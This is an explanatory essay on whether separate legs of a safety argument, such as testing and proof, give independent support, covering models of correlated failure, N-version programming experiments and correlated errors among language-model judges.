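The result depends on several conditions, which *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) sets out in its version of the model:

- The sources estimate the same unknown quantity, and their errors follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve.
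- The errors average zero and all have the same variance.
- Every pair of sources has the same correlation.
- The person combining the estimates has no prior opinion about the quantity.

That person must also know ρ, the correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between opinions. Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which experts' opinions had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures don't measure shared errors, because two doctors who are both right about every patient would also agree perfectly.

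Researchers can measure the errors of language models that judge text directly, by using items with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.206 among ten models, but they were still worth only 3.51 independent judges.

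Using the equivalent number to calculate the doubt left by several legs would be a mistake, because the formula measures how precise an average is, while a safety argument with several legs fails when all of them mislead at once. In the example with the shared assumption, the correlation between the failures of any two legs is 0.31, so the formula would treat an unlimited number of legs as about 3.2 independent ones. Three independent legs with a doubt of 0.145 each would leave a total doubt of about 0.003, and 3.2 would leave even less, but the doubt in the example never falls below 0.05.

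## Can a second favourable leg lower confidence?

Littlewood and Wright found cases in a mathematical model where a second favourable leg lowers confidence. In these cases, an assessor who has seen thousands of tests without a failure learns that a proof has also succeeded, and becomes less confident that the software is safe enough. Either result alone would have raised the assessor's confidence.

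Bloomfield and Littlewood's simpler formulas fix the doubt about each leg's assumptions in advance, so a second favourable leg can at worst leave confidence unchanged. Littlewood and Wright let the evidence change that doubt, so a clean test record can also make the assessor doubt the oracle, which decides whether each output is right.

### A model of testing and proof

The model has five main quantities. The assessor can see two of them, the test result and the proof result. The other three are hidden: the software's true probability of failure on demand (pfd), whether the specification is right, and whether the oracle is right. An arrow in the diagram means that one quantity directly influences another.

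```
              Specification right?
              /        |        \
             v         v         \
   Oracle right?    True pfd      \
             \       /    \        \
              v     v      v        v
            Test result    Proof result
```

The arrows from the specification connect the two legs. Software built to a wrong specification is more likely to have a bad pfd. The specification and the oracle may also tend to be wrong together, and the assessor decides how strong that connection is. The assessor then uses the rules of probability to infer the hidden quantities from the two visible results.

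Littlewood and Wright make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- If the specification is wrong, the proof always succeeds, however bad the software is.
- If the oracle is wrong, the tests never report a failure, however often the software fails.

The testers notice every failure if the oracle is correct. Even with a correct specification, the proof is dependable but not infallible, since it may reject a perfect program or, more dangerously, accept a faulty one.

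A full calculation needs twelve numbers, most of which describe what the assessor believed beforehand. The model also assumes that the simulated demands match real ones perfectly, so it leaves out one of the main doubts about testing. Unless stated otherwise, the claim is that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

### What the second leg usually adds

In Littlewood and Wright's first comparison, the assessor sees an 80% chance that the specification is right, the same chance that the oracle is right, and a 10% chance that both are wrong. A successful proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and 4,602 failure-free tests alone leave 0.074. With both, the doubt is 0.062, so the proof adds little to the tests.

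Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.009, about a seventh of the correct figure. Part of this error would occur even if the legs shared no assumptions, because multiplying counts the assessor's starting confidence twice. The assessor in this example is 79% confident before seeing any evidence, and both single-leg figures already include that confidence. If the two results were unrelated once we knew whether the claim was true, the correct doubt would be about 0.042. The connection between the legs raises it to 0.062.

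By the model's formula, about 94% of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. The good results also raise the probability of this from 10% to about 20%, because the proof and tests are certain to find no fault when the specification and oracle are both wrong, but often expose one when both are right.

Littlewood and Wright also give an example in which the second leg is far more useful. Proof and testing each leave a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045. Unusually, the oracle in this example is wrong in 62% of the cases where the specification is right, but in only 29% of those where the specification is wrong, so each leg tends to be sound where the other is not. The paper calls the association between the two assumptions positive, but the probabilities it prints, which reproduce its results, make the association negative.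 With a positive association of the same size, the combined doubt would be about 0.09.

A further example varies the oracle but keeps the proof, the number of tests and the assessor's doubt about the specification the same. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the proof is infallible whenever the specification is right, so the oracle matters only when the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always right in those cases, the doubt after both successes is 0.00022. If it is always wrong, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as large.

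These figures show why nobody can calculate the combined confidence from the confidence in each leg alone. It also depends on a separate belief about how the legs' assumptions are connected, and Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to build a two-legged model out of two one-legged ones.

### Results that are too good

A single leg can lower confidence too. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure.

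The assessor believed that, if the specification was right, the software's pfd was probably about 1 in 2,500. That pfd satisfies the claim but should produce about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none is so surprising that the assessor's probability that the oracle is defective rises from 0.6% to 47%.

That alone would only make the tests uninformative. But this assessor also believes the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, so doubt about the specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. If the specification is wrong, the assessor expects the software to fail on about a third of demands. Littlewood and Wright describe good software and a bad oracle as "rival explanations" of the same clean record.

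In another example, a successful proof also lowers confidence, from 99.97% to 77%, because the assessor thought the proof was unlikely to succeed unless the specification was wrong.

### The reversal

Using only evidence that raises confidence by itself does not always prevent the problem in those examples. Littlewood and Wright checked this by looking for two legs that each raise confidence alone but give less confidence together than one of them does alone. They found the following case, with 10,006 tests.

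| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 0.03% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% | 3.9% |
| Clean tests | 99.963% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.71% | 3.7% |

Both legs together give more confidence than the assessor had at the start, and slightly more than the proof alone. But an assessor who already had the test results would lose confidence on hearing about the proof. Doubt would rise nearly ninetyfold, from less than 0.04% to 3.3%.

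Among a million programs that have all passed the tests, distributed according to this assessor's beliefs, about 420 would have a wrong specification, and in almost all of those the oracle would be wrong too. The tests would therefore provide no information about these programs, and about 370 of them would violate the claim. Almost all the rest of the million would satisfy it.

Now the makers try to prove each program correct. All 420 programs with a wrong specification pass, because the proof always succeeds in that case. Of the other 999,580, only about 10,900 pass, because this assessor thinks very few programs are perfect, and the proof almost never succeeds for an imperfect one, even one that would fail only once in a billion demands. That leaves about 11,300 programs instead of a million, and the 370 bad ones are now 3.3% of them.

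The proof removed many good programs but hardly any bad ones, because the tests had already removed the bad programs with right specifications. Neither leg could detect the bad programs that remained, so the proof made them a larger share of the programs left. Without the tests, the proof would have helped by removing many bad programs with right specifications.

Two redundant shutdown channels cannot interfere in this way, because the pair is always at least as reliable as the better channel. Littlewood and Wright had expected arguments to behave similarly, and the result surprised them.

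### Is the reversal realistic?

Littlewood and Wright doubt that a real expert would hold the beliefs in this example. The assessor is virtually certain that the specification is right, yet gives considerable probability to the software failing on almost every demand. They say their results do not show whether a reversal would happen when real experts assess real systems.

The reversal can also occur with less strange beliefs. In the first comparison, where the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, it appears if the connection between them is strong enough. Suppose that the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is wrong. By the same formula, confidence is then 79.4% at the start, 87.7% after the proof alone, 91.2% after the tests alone and 89.6% after both. Adding the proof to the tests therefore lowers confidence slightly, by 1.6 percentage points,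 even though each leg raises it when used alone.

Littlewood and Wright suggest that such a strong connection may be implausible. With these settings, though, the proof starts to lower confidence once the oracle is wrong about 70% of the time when the specification is wrong. Testers who take their expected answers straight from the specification could easily push the rate above 70%.

The drop in confidence also depends on the pessimistic assumptions. Mistaken requirements sometimes contradict each other or the program, so a proof might succeed only three-quarters of the time when the specification is wrong. In the example with the strongest connection, adding the proof would then raise confidence slightly. Littlewood and Wright accept that their assumptions may exaggerate the effect, but they expect that it could still occur under somewhat less pessimistic ones.

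The order of the legs also matters. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case where each leg raises confidence on its own but clean tests lower it after a successful proof. They found none and conjecture that their model rules it out. The tests may still add almost nothing, though. In one example, a proof raises confidence from 59.1% to 67.02%, and 19,921 clean tests then raise it only to 67.03%. Those tests alone would have raised it to 70.8%, so a successful proof that followed them would lower confidence to 67.03%. The assessor in this example gives the specification a 43% chance of being wrong.

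For a claim of perfection, meaning that the software never fails, Littlewood and Wright prove that adding clean tests to a successful proof never lowers confidence. A perfect program always passes its tests, whether the oracle is right or wrong, so clean tests can rule out only imperfect programs. The same reasoning does not apply to adding a proof to a test record, because in this model a perfect program can fail the proof.

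### When varied evidence confirms less

The advice to build a second leg from different material rests on what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Those other things include how convincing each piece of evidence would be by itself. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the thesis has exceptions, even though it seems obvious.

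In their model, a scientist tests a consequence of a hypothesis with an instrument that may be unreliable. A reliable instrument always reports correctly. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the facts are.

In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts at 50% and each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise confidence in the hypothesis to 80%, compared with 77% for two from different instruments. Using the same instrument twice raises confidence more because an unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row. The scientist's trust in the single instrument therefore grows from 20% to 76%, while trust in each of two different instruments grows to 46%.

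Bovens and Hartmann give the exact condition for this result. If r is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one reports positively, repeating the same check with the same instrument is better when

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2.

Both r and a must therefore be below one half. The exception arises with instruments that scientists distrust and that seldom give false positives.

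#### A worked case

Both ways of adding a second report in that comparison raise confidence. Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower it. The following made-up numbers illustrate how.

An engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a long pipe is corroding. If it is, each section has a 20% chance of containing a crack; if not, each has a 2% chance. The crack detector has an 80% chance of working, in which case it is always right. A faulty detector signals a crack 90% of the time, whether or not there is one.

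The detector signals a crack in the first section, and confidence in corrosion rises from 50% to 63%. The engineer then moves the same detector to another section, where it signals a crack again, and confidence falls to 54%.

Cracks are fairly rare even in a corroding pipe, so two crack signals in a row are more likely to come from a faulty detector than from real cracks. The engineer's trust in the detector falls from 80% to 33% after the first signal and to 9% after the second. By then the signals are very weak evidence about the pipe, and confidence has almost returned to its starting level.

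#### Random faults and fixed faults

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources do not usually behave like coin tosses. He treated them as systematically biased, so that a faulty detector always gives the same answer. Repeating a check with the same detector then adds nothing, because a working detector and a faulty one would both repeat their first answer. In Bovens and Hartmann's two-instrument case, the repeated report would leave confidence at 65% instead of raising it to 80%, and the second instrument would again be the better choice.

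Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, extended this analysis to sources that report on different consequences of a hypothesis. The table applies both kinds of fault to the pipe. Under the second kind, a faulty detector has a 90% chance of being stuck on "crack" and a 10% chance of being stuck on "no crack".

| Signals of a crack | Confidence if faulty detectors signal at random | Confidence if faulty detectors are stuck |
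|---|---|---|
| One signal | 63% | 63% |
| Second signal, same detector, same section | 64% | 63% |
| Second signal, same detector, another section | 54% | 54% |
| Second signal, new detector, same section | 81% | 81% |
| Second signal, new detector, another section | 75% | 75% |

*Confidence that the pipe is corroding, from a starting point of 50%. The numbers are illustrative.*

Confidence still falls to 54% with a different kind of fault. In both columns a new detector is better than the old one, which is the part of the thesis that Claveau's change restores. Claveau and Grenier prove that, with stuck sources, separate sources always do better in this comparison.

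They also prove that checking a different consequence does not always help. Here, two detectors pointed at the same section give 81%, while two pointed at different sections give 75%, although the second arrangement is more varied. When both detectors signal a crack in the same section, a crack there is nearly certain, and even one crack is strong evidence of corrosion. When the signals come from different sections, each possible crack is reported by only one detector.

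Claveau had hoped to save the thesis by restricting it to reasonably trustworthy sources. When he allowed for partly independent sources, it failed in his model only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. That restriction is not enough when the evidence concerns different consequences, because the thesis fails in the pipe example even though each detector is 80% likely to be reliable. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

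*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises a more basic simplification in both models, which assume that a faulty source's reports carry no information about the facts, whether the source is random or stuck. The same criticism applies to Littlewood and Wright's wrong oracle, which never reports a failure. A real oracle that is wrong about one kind of emergency would probably still detect a software crash.

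#### How the two reversals differ

Confidence falls in both the pipe and reactor examples because of suspicion about the means of checking, but the suspicion works differently. In the pipe example, the engineer used one detector twice. Bovens and Hartmann prove that the second signal could not have lowered confidence if it had come from a separate detector whose reliability was independent of the first's. At the reactor, the proof and the tests are separate methods, each with its own standard of correctness. The second favourable result can still lower confidence there because the assessor believes that the two standards tend to be wrong together.

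A broken detector is no evidence about the pipe, so discovering the fault can move the engineer's confidence back towards 50% but not below it. A wrong specification makes bad software more likely, so evidence of one can leave an assessor less confident than before any testing or proof began, as the 17,921 clean tests did. For the same reason, the guarantee for separate detectors doesn't apply to the reactor.

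### Ruling out rival explanations

If variety and independence are imperfect guides, an engineer needs another way to choose a second leg. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach proposes one based on how scientists use varied experiments to support a conclusion.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant species, so he tried pollen from others, which moved too. He then considered a vital force in living matter, but ruled it out when powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, moved in the same way. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the fluid's internal movements must cause it.

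These experiments were not independent in the sense used here for legs. Brown suspended both the pollen and the minerals in water, under similar conditions. If the water or the method of suspension had distorted the pollen result, it would probably have distorted the mineral result too. Schupbach argues that the mineral experiment still provided the relevant kind of diversity, because it could distinguish Perrin's explanation from one of its rivals.

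On this view, a new line of evidence helps when a rival explanation accounts for all the results so far but would make the new result surprising. The new evidence need not differ from the earlier evidence in any other way. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, takes inspiration from the philosopher Paul Horwich, who counted evidence as varied when it excludes many competing hypotheses.

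Bovens and Hartmann object that Horwich's account stretches the ordinary meaning of variety, because it would allow a single piece of evidence to be more varied than another single piece. They say a recent tick bite and a characteristic rash are better evidence of Lyme disease than vomiting and fever because they are more diagnostic, not because they are more diverse. This is a fair point about the word, but an engineer choosing a second leg has more use for a diagnostic leg than for one that merely looks different.

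This account explains the reversal in the reactor example. After thousands of clean tests, the main alternative to "the software is good" is that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs and wrote the misunderstanding into both the specification and the oracle. Although a proof is a very different method from testing, its success does not rule this out, since the proof would succeed in that case too. In Littlewood and Wright's example, the proof is even more likely to succeed if the engineers were mistaken than if they were right.

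A more useful second leg would probably fail if the engineers had misunderstood the reactor. Tests could do this if the testers derived the expected answers from the plant's physics rather than the specification, and did not repeat the engineers' mistake. In the earlier example, the doubt was 0.098 or 0.00022 depending on whether the oracle remained right when the specification was wrong.

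## Why do separate efforts make the same mistakes?

People who work separately on a problem often make the same mistakes because some parts of it are hard for almost everyone. Researchers first developed this explanation for computer programs, where they can run two versions on the same inputs and count how often both fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood later applied the explanation to arguments.

The programs came from work on N-version programming, first proposed in 1978 (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the finished system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Advocates hoped the versions would fail independently, so that two versions that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million.

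### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this hope was too optimistic. They imagined choosing two versions at random from all the programs that people might write for a given specification. An input's difficulty is the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

If an input has a difficulty of 0.1, each version fails on it with probability 0.1, and both fail with probability 0.01. On any one known input, then, the versions fail independently. To find how often the pair fails in use, we average the squared difficulty over all inputs, giving more weight to those that arise more often:

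chance that both fail = average of difficulty² = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, and it is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if every input that arises is equally hard.

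For example, suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, that 10% of versions fail on each hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. An average version fails on 1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since a tenth of inputs are hard, the actual probability of joint failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times as high.

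Before we know whether the first version has failed on an input, the second has a 1% chance of failing on it. If the first fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises to 10%.

| How difficulty is spread | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of versions | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A tenth of inputs defeat 10% of versions, the rest none | 0.01 | 0.001 |
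| A hundredth of inputs defeat all versions, the rest none | 0.01 | 0.01 |

*Illustrative values. Only the first row matches independence, and in the last row a second version adds nothing.*

Adding more versions also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In the middle row, the chance that three versions all fail is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

The effect can be large even if most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives a contrived example in which 99% of demands are easy for every program. One program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, the pair would fail together on about 0.003% of demands.

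In this model, the versions are already as separate as possible. Separating the teams further would not remove the extra term, because that term comes from the problem and the way people solve it, not from contact between the teams.

### Different methods, different difficulties

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each input now has two difficulties. For one version built with each method,

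chance that both fail = (average difficulty with A) × (average difficulty with B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other, and negative if they tend to be easy with the other. With negative covariance, two versions can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

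Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard for each method, each hard input causes 10% of the versions built with that method to fail, and no other inputs cause failures. If methods A and B have no hard inputs in common, a version built with A and a version built with B never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. That is half the chance for two versions built with A, but five times what independence predicts.

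Even if the covariance is positive, two equally good methods should produce a better pair than one method used twice. This is the argument for forced diversity in software, which Airbus used for the A320's flight control programs.

Using a different method for the second version may not reduce joint failures if that method is worse. Suppose versions built with method A fail only on a hard tenth of inputs, where 10% of them fail. Of the versions built with method B, 20% fail on those inputs and 80% fail on another tenth. B's versions fail mostly on different inputs from A's, yet one version of each type would fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, twice the 0.001 for two versions built with A.

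Engineers also seldom know which inputs a method makes hard. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. But the estimate needed 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, far more than any real project would have. Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived in their review.

The same reasoning applies to a reactor with one channel that measures temperature and another that measures pressure. Different sensors are unlikely to break together, but the same events may be hard to program for in both channels. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want positive evidence for any claim that design faults rarely make such channels fail together.

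### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other.

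Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million simulated inputs and compared its output with that of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently at their observed rates. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Every shared fault affected versions from both universities, so the faults did not reflect the teaching at just one of them.

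Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but handled only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest, as the explanation based on difficulty would predict.

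The experiment did not prove that extra versions are useless, although people often cite it as if it did. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) used the same data to study pairs with one version from each university. These pairs failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/64 as often as an average single version failed. The excess is more than tenfold here because an input that makes eight versions fail counts once in the total of 1,255 but makes many different pairs fail.

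Engineers can't use either ratio as a rule for their next project. If both versions became 100 times more reliable, the first ratio would imply a joint failure about once in a billion demands, and the second about once in 10 million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that would justify choosing one ratio over the other.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the programmers were students, that the testing was inadequate and that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own experiment, teams wrote six versions of a program, each in a different language. Among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

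*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* appeared nearly five years after Knight and Leveson's first publication. Its strongest point is that the UCLA group counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns failures on the same input. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Two versions can therefore fail together even if nobody can find a mistake they share.

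A later NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly, also supports them. The team ran 20 versions on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The extra versions were again useful, as single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and groups of three on 0.02%.

The criticism about students has some merit. Twenty-one of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several faults that appeared in other versions. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and said they did not know whether it would extend to others.

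More testing might not have removed the shared faults either. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, testing mostly removes faults found in only one version, and shared faults make up a larger proportion of those that remain.

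Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that the most critical software needs.

### Overconfidence in physics

Physicists have measured constants such as the speed of light many times, and they publish an uncertainty with each value. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined the historical record and found that these uncertainties were consistently too small.

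The blog Overcoming Bias summarises some of their figures. If physicists judge their uncertainty correctly, only 2% of true values should lie outside their 98% confidence ranges. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the proportion ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

The physicists' ranges could have been too narrow without a shared mistake. Each laboratory might have underestimated its errors for its own reasons, and the results would then scatter widely around the true value. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 look more like a shared mistake, because they converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. This is an example of the "bandwagon effect", in which physicists who know the accepted value may look harder for errors when their own result disagrees with it. The students who wrote the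 27 programs could not have influenced each other this way, because they did not see each other's results.

Bloomfield and Littlewood take the physicists' record as a warning to engineers, who can hardly expect to understand their systems better than physicists understand theirs. But people do not always overrate their own work. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

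### From programs to arguments

Eckhardt and Lee argued that separately written programs share mistakes because some inputs are harder to program for than others. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions of two legs to be dependent for a similar reason, which is that some systems are harder to understand than others. A false assumption in one leg is therefore a reason to trust the other less.

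Suppose, with made-up numbers, that engineers misunderstand a fifth of systems. For those systems, each leg's assumptions have a 50% chance of being false, and for the rest they are always true. Each leg then has an assumption doubt of 0.1. If the legs were independent, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false would be 0.01, but it is actually 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the earlier example with two testing legs, this increase lowered confidence from 89.1% to 85.5%.

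The comparison with programs may make legs look more dependent than they are. Testing and proof are different methods, so the model by Littlewood and Miller fits them better, and the extra term could be small or even negative. Bloomfield and Littlewood also suggest, though only as the optimistic view, that we may understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of systems, which would make forced diversity easier to achieve.

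The comparison with Knight and Leveson's experiment may make legs look more independent than they are. Their programmers all worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and Knight and Leveson attributed none of the shared faults to that specification. Two legs about a real reactor can also share a mistake that comes from the reactor's specification.

Keeping people apart can make such mistakes more likely. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to each other. Separate teams of safety analysts would face the same tradeoff.

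There is little direct evidence about whether separate safety arguments share mistakes. Researchers can run 27 programs a million times, but they cannot do the same with a safety case. Each system usually has only one argument of each kind, and a false assumption may go undiscovered for years, or forever.

### When language models do the work

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with this. Models can also write tests and grade the results. If two legs rely on different models for this work, the legs' independence depends partly on how often the models make the same errors.

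The two 2026 studies of models as judges, described earlier, provide some evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 items in 1,000. If the models had been equally accurate and their errors independent, each would have needed to be wrong about 72% of the time to produce that result. It is much more likely that some items were hard for all of them, though an error in the answer key would also make all nine appear wrong.

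The correlations in these studies can be converted into a chance of joint error. If two models each err on a proportion p of items, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

chance that both err = p² + ρp(1 − p).

As in the formulas for programs, the first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the effect of shared difficulty. The table uses a made-up error rate of 10% for each model.

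| Correlation between errors | Chance that both err | Chance that the second errs if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.206 (average in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 2.9% | 29% |
| 0.391 (average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 4.5% | 45% |

Both studies concern models that judge text, so the correlations could be higher or lower for models that write programs or tests. If the correlations were similar, a developer who used one model to write the expected answers for one leg and another to grade the results for a second leg could not multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both models err on the same item. At a correlation of 0.391, that chance would be 4.5 times the product.

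## What may be claimed when nobody knows how dependent the legs are?

An assessor who knows nothing about how two legs depend on each other can usually claim no more confidence than the better leg gives alone. To claim more, the assessor needs some reason to think that one leg would hold where the other fails. Bloomfield and Rushby worked out the arithmetic in December 2025, as part of a method for calculating confidence in a whole safety case.

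### Removing reasons for doubt

In their example of testing and static analysis as two legs for the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, each leg removes some of the reasons to doubt the claim. The confidence that a leg gives is the share it removes, weighted by probability, and the confidence from two legs is the share that at least one of them removes:

combined confidence = confidence from testing + confidence from static analysis − share removed by both.

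We subtract the last term because the first two both include it.

Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%. If the legs are independent, static analysis removes 90% of the 5% doubt that testing leaves, so 0.5% remains and the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, the "product of doubts".

The calculation assumes that the assessor started with no confidence in the claim, since multiplying would count any starting confidence twice.

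### When the overlap is unknown

Without independence, the combined confidence depends on how many of the same doubts the two legs remove. If testing has already removed every doubt that static analysis removes, the combined confidence is just that of testing. If the legs overlap as little as possible, the combined confidence is the sum of their confidences, up to 100%. These two extremes are the Fréchet bounds.

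| Confidence from each leg | Complete overlap | Independent legs | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 49% | 49% | 74% | 98% |
| 95% and 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |

The range looks much narrower for the stronger pair, but the doubt could still be anywhere from zero to 5%. An assessor who wrongly assumes the legs are independent could understate the doubt by a factor of ten.

Engineers may aim for the right-hand column by giving each leg different concerns to address. This works best when each leg covers only part of the problem. If one leg removes 95% of the doubts and the other removes 90%, they must overlap on at least 85% of the doubts.

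An assessor can narrow the range by estimating how likely static analysis is to have missed something that testing missed. The combined doubt is 5% multiplied by that probability. If that probability is 10%, the combined confidence is 99.5%, the same as for independent legs. If it is 50%, the combined confidence is 97.5%, and if it is 100%, static analysis adds no confidence. When an assessor cannot make a rough estimate, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the difference matters.

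The better leg's figure is a safe lower bound only if the other leg's success doesn't cast doubt on it. In this method a leg can only remove doubts, so a second leg never reduces confidence. But in Littlewood and Wright's 2007 model, a successful proof could make a shared mistake more probable and leave an assessor less confident than the tests alone had.

### The claim that the legs are diverse

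Anyone who multiplies the legs' doubts together assumes that the legs are diverse enough and together sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby make this assumption the sideclaim of the step, so they multiply the combined confidence by their confidence in the sideclaim. If the combined confidence is 99.5% and confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, the result is 0.9 × 0.995, which gives their figure of 89.5%.

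They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95% confidence, so adding static analysis appears to have reduced confidence by more than five percentage points, although it found nothing wrong. By this rule, an assessor would need more than 95.5% confidence in the sideclaim before static analysis seemed worth adding.

The result changes if we ask what happens when the sideclaim is false. Suppose that only independence fails. The better leg still stands, so the assessor has 99.5% confidence in nine cases out of ten and at least 95% in the other:

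0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

That is about 99%, well above the figure for testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of weighting elsewhere to estimate the risk from a system whose safety argument might be wrong.

Their 89.5% requires a stricter reading, in which a false sideclaim leaves the main claim with no support. This fits their logic, where the main claim follows only from the legs and the sideclaim together. But a false sideclaim removes the support from testing only if the sideclaim includes something that testing also needs, such as the assumption that both teams examined the version of the program that the machine will run.

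On that reading, though, testing alone gives 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, rather than 95%, and adding static analysis raises this to 89.5%. The second leg helps on both readings. It seemed to do harm only because the 89.5% figure includes doubt about the sideclaim and the 95% figure doesn't.

It would be clearer to split the sideclaim in two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 5% chance that only independence fails and a 5% chance that something both legs need is false. The combined confidence is then 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 94.3%, compared with 90.25% for testing alone. Most of the remaining 5.7% doubt comes from the shared assumption, and the total cannot fall below 5% while both legs depend on it.

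### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is better justified in a related problem, which concerns two channels of a machine rather than two legs of an argument. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) took the idea from Sizewell B. Nobody could plausibly claim that the large program in its primary protection system had no faults, but the hard-wired secondary system was so much simpler that its designers might have got it completely right.

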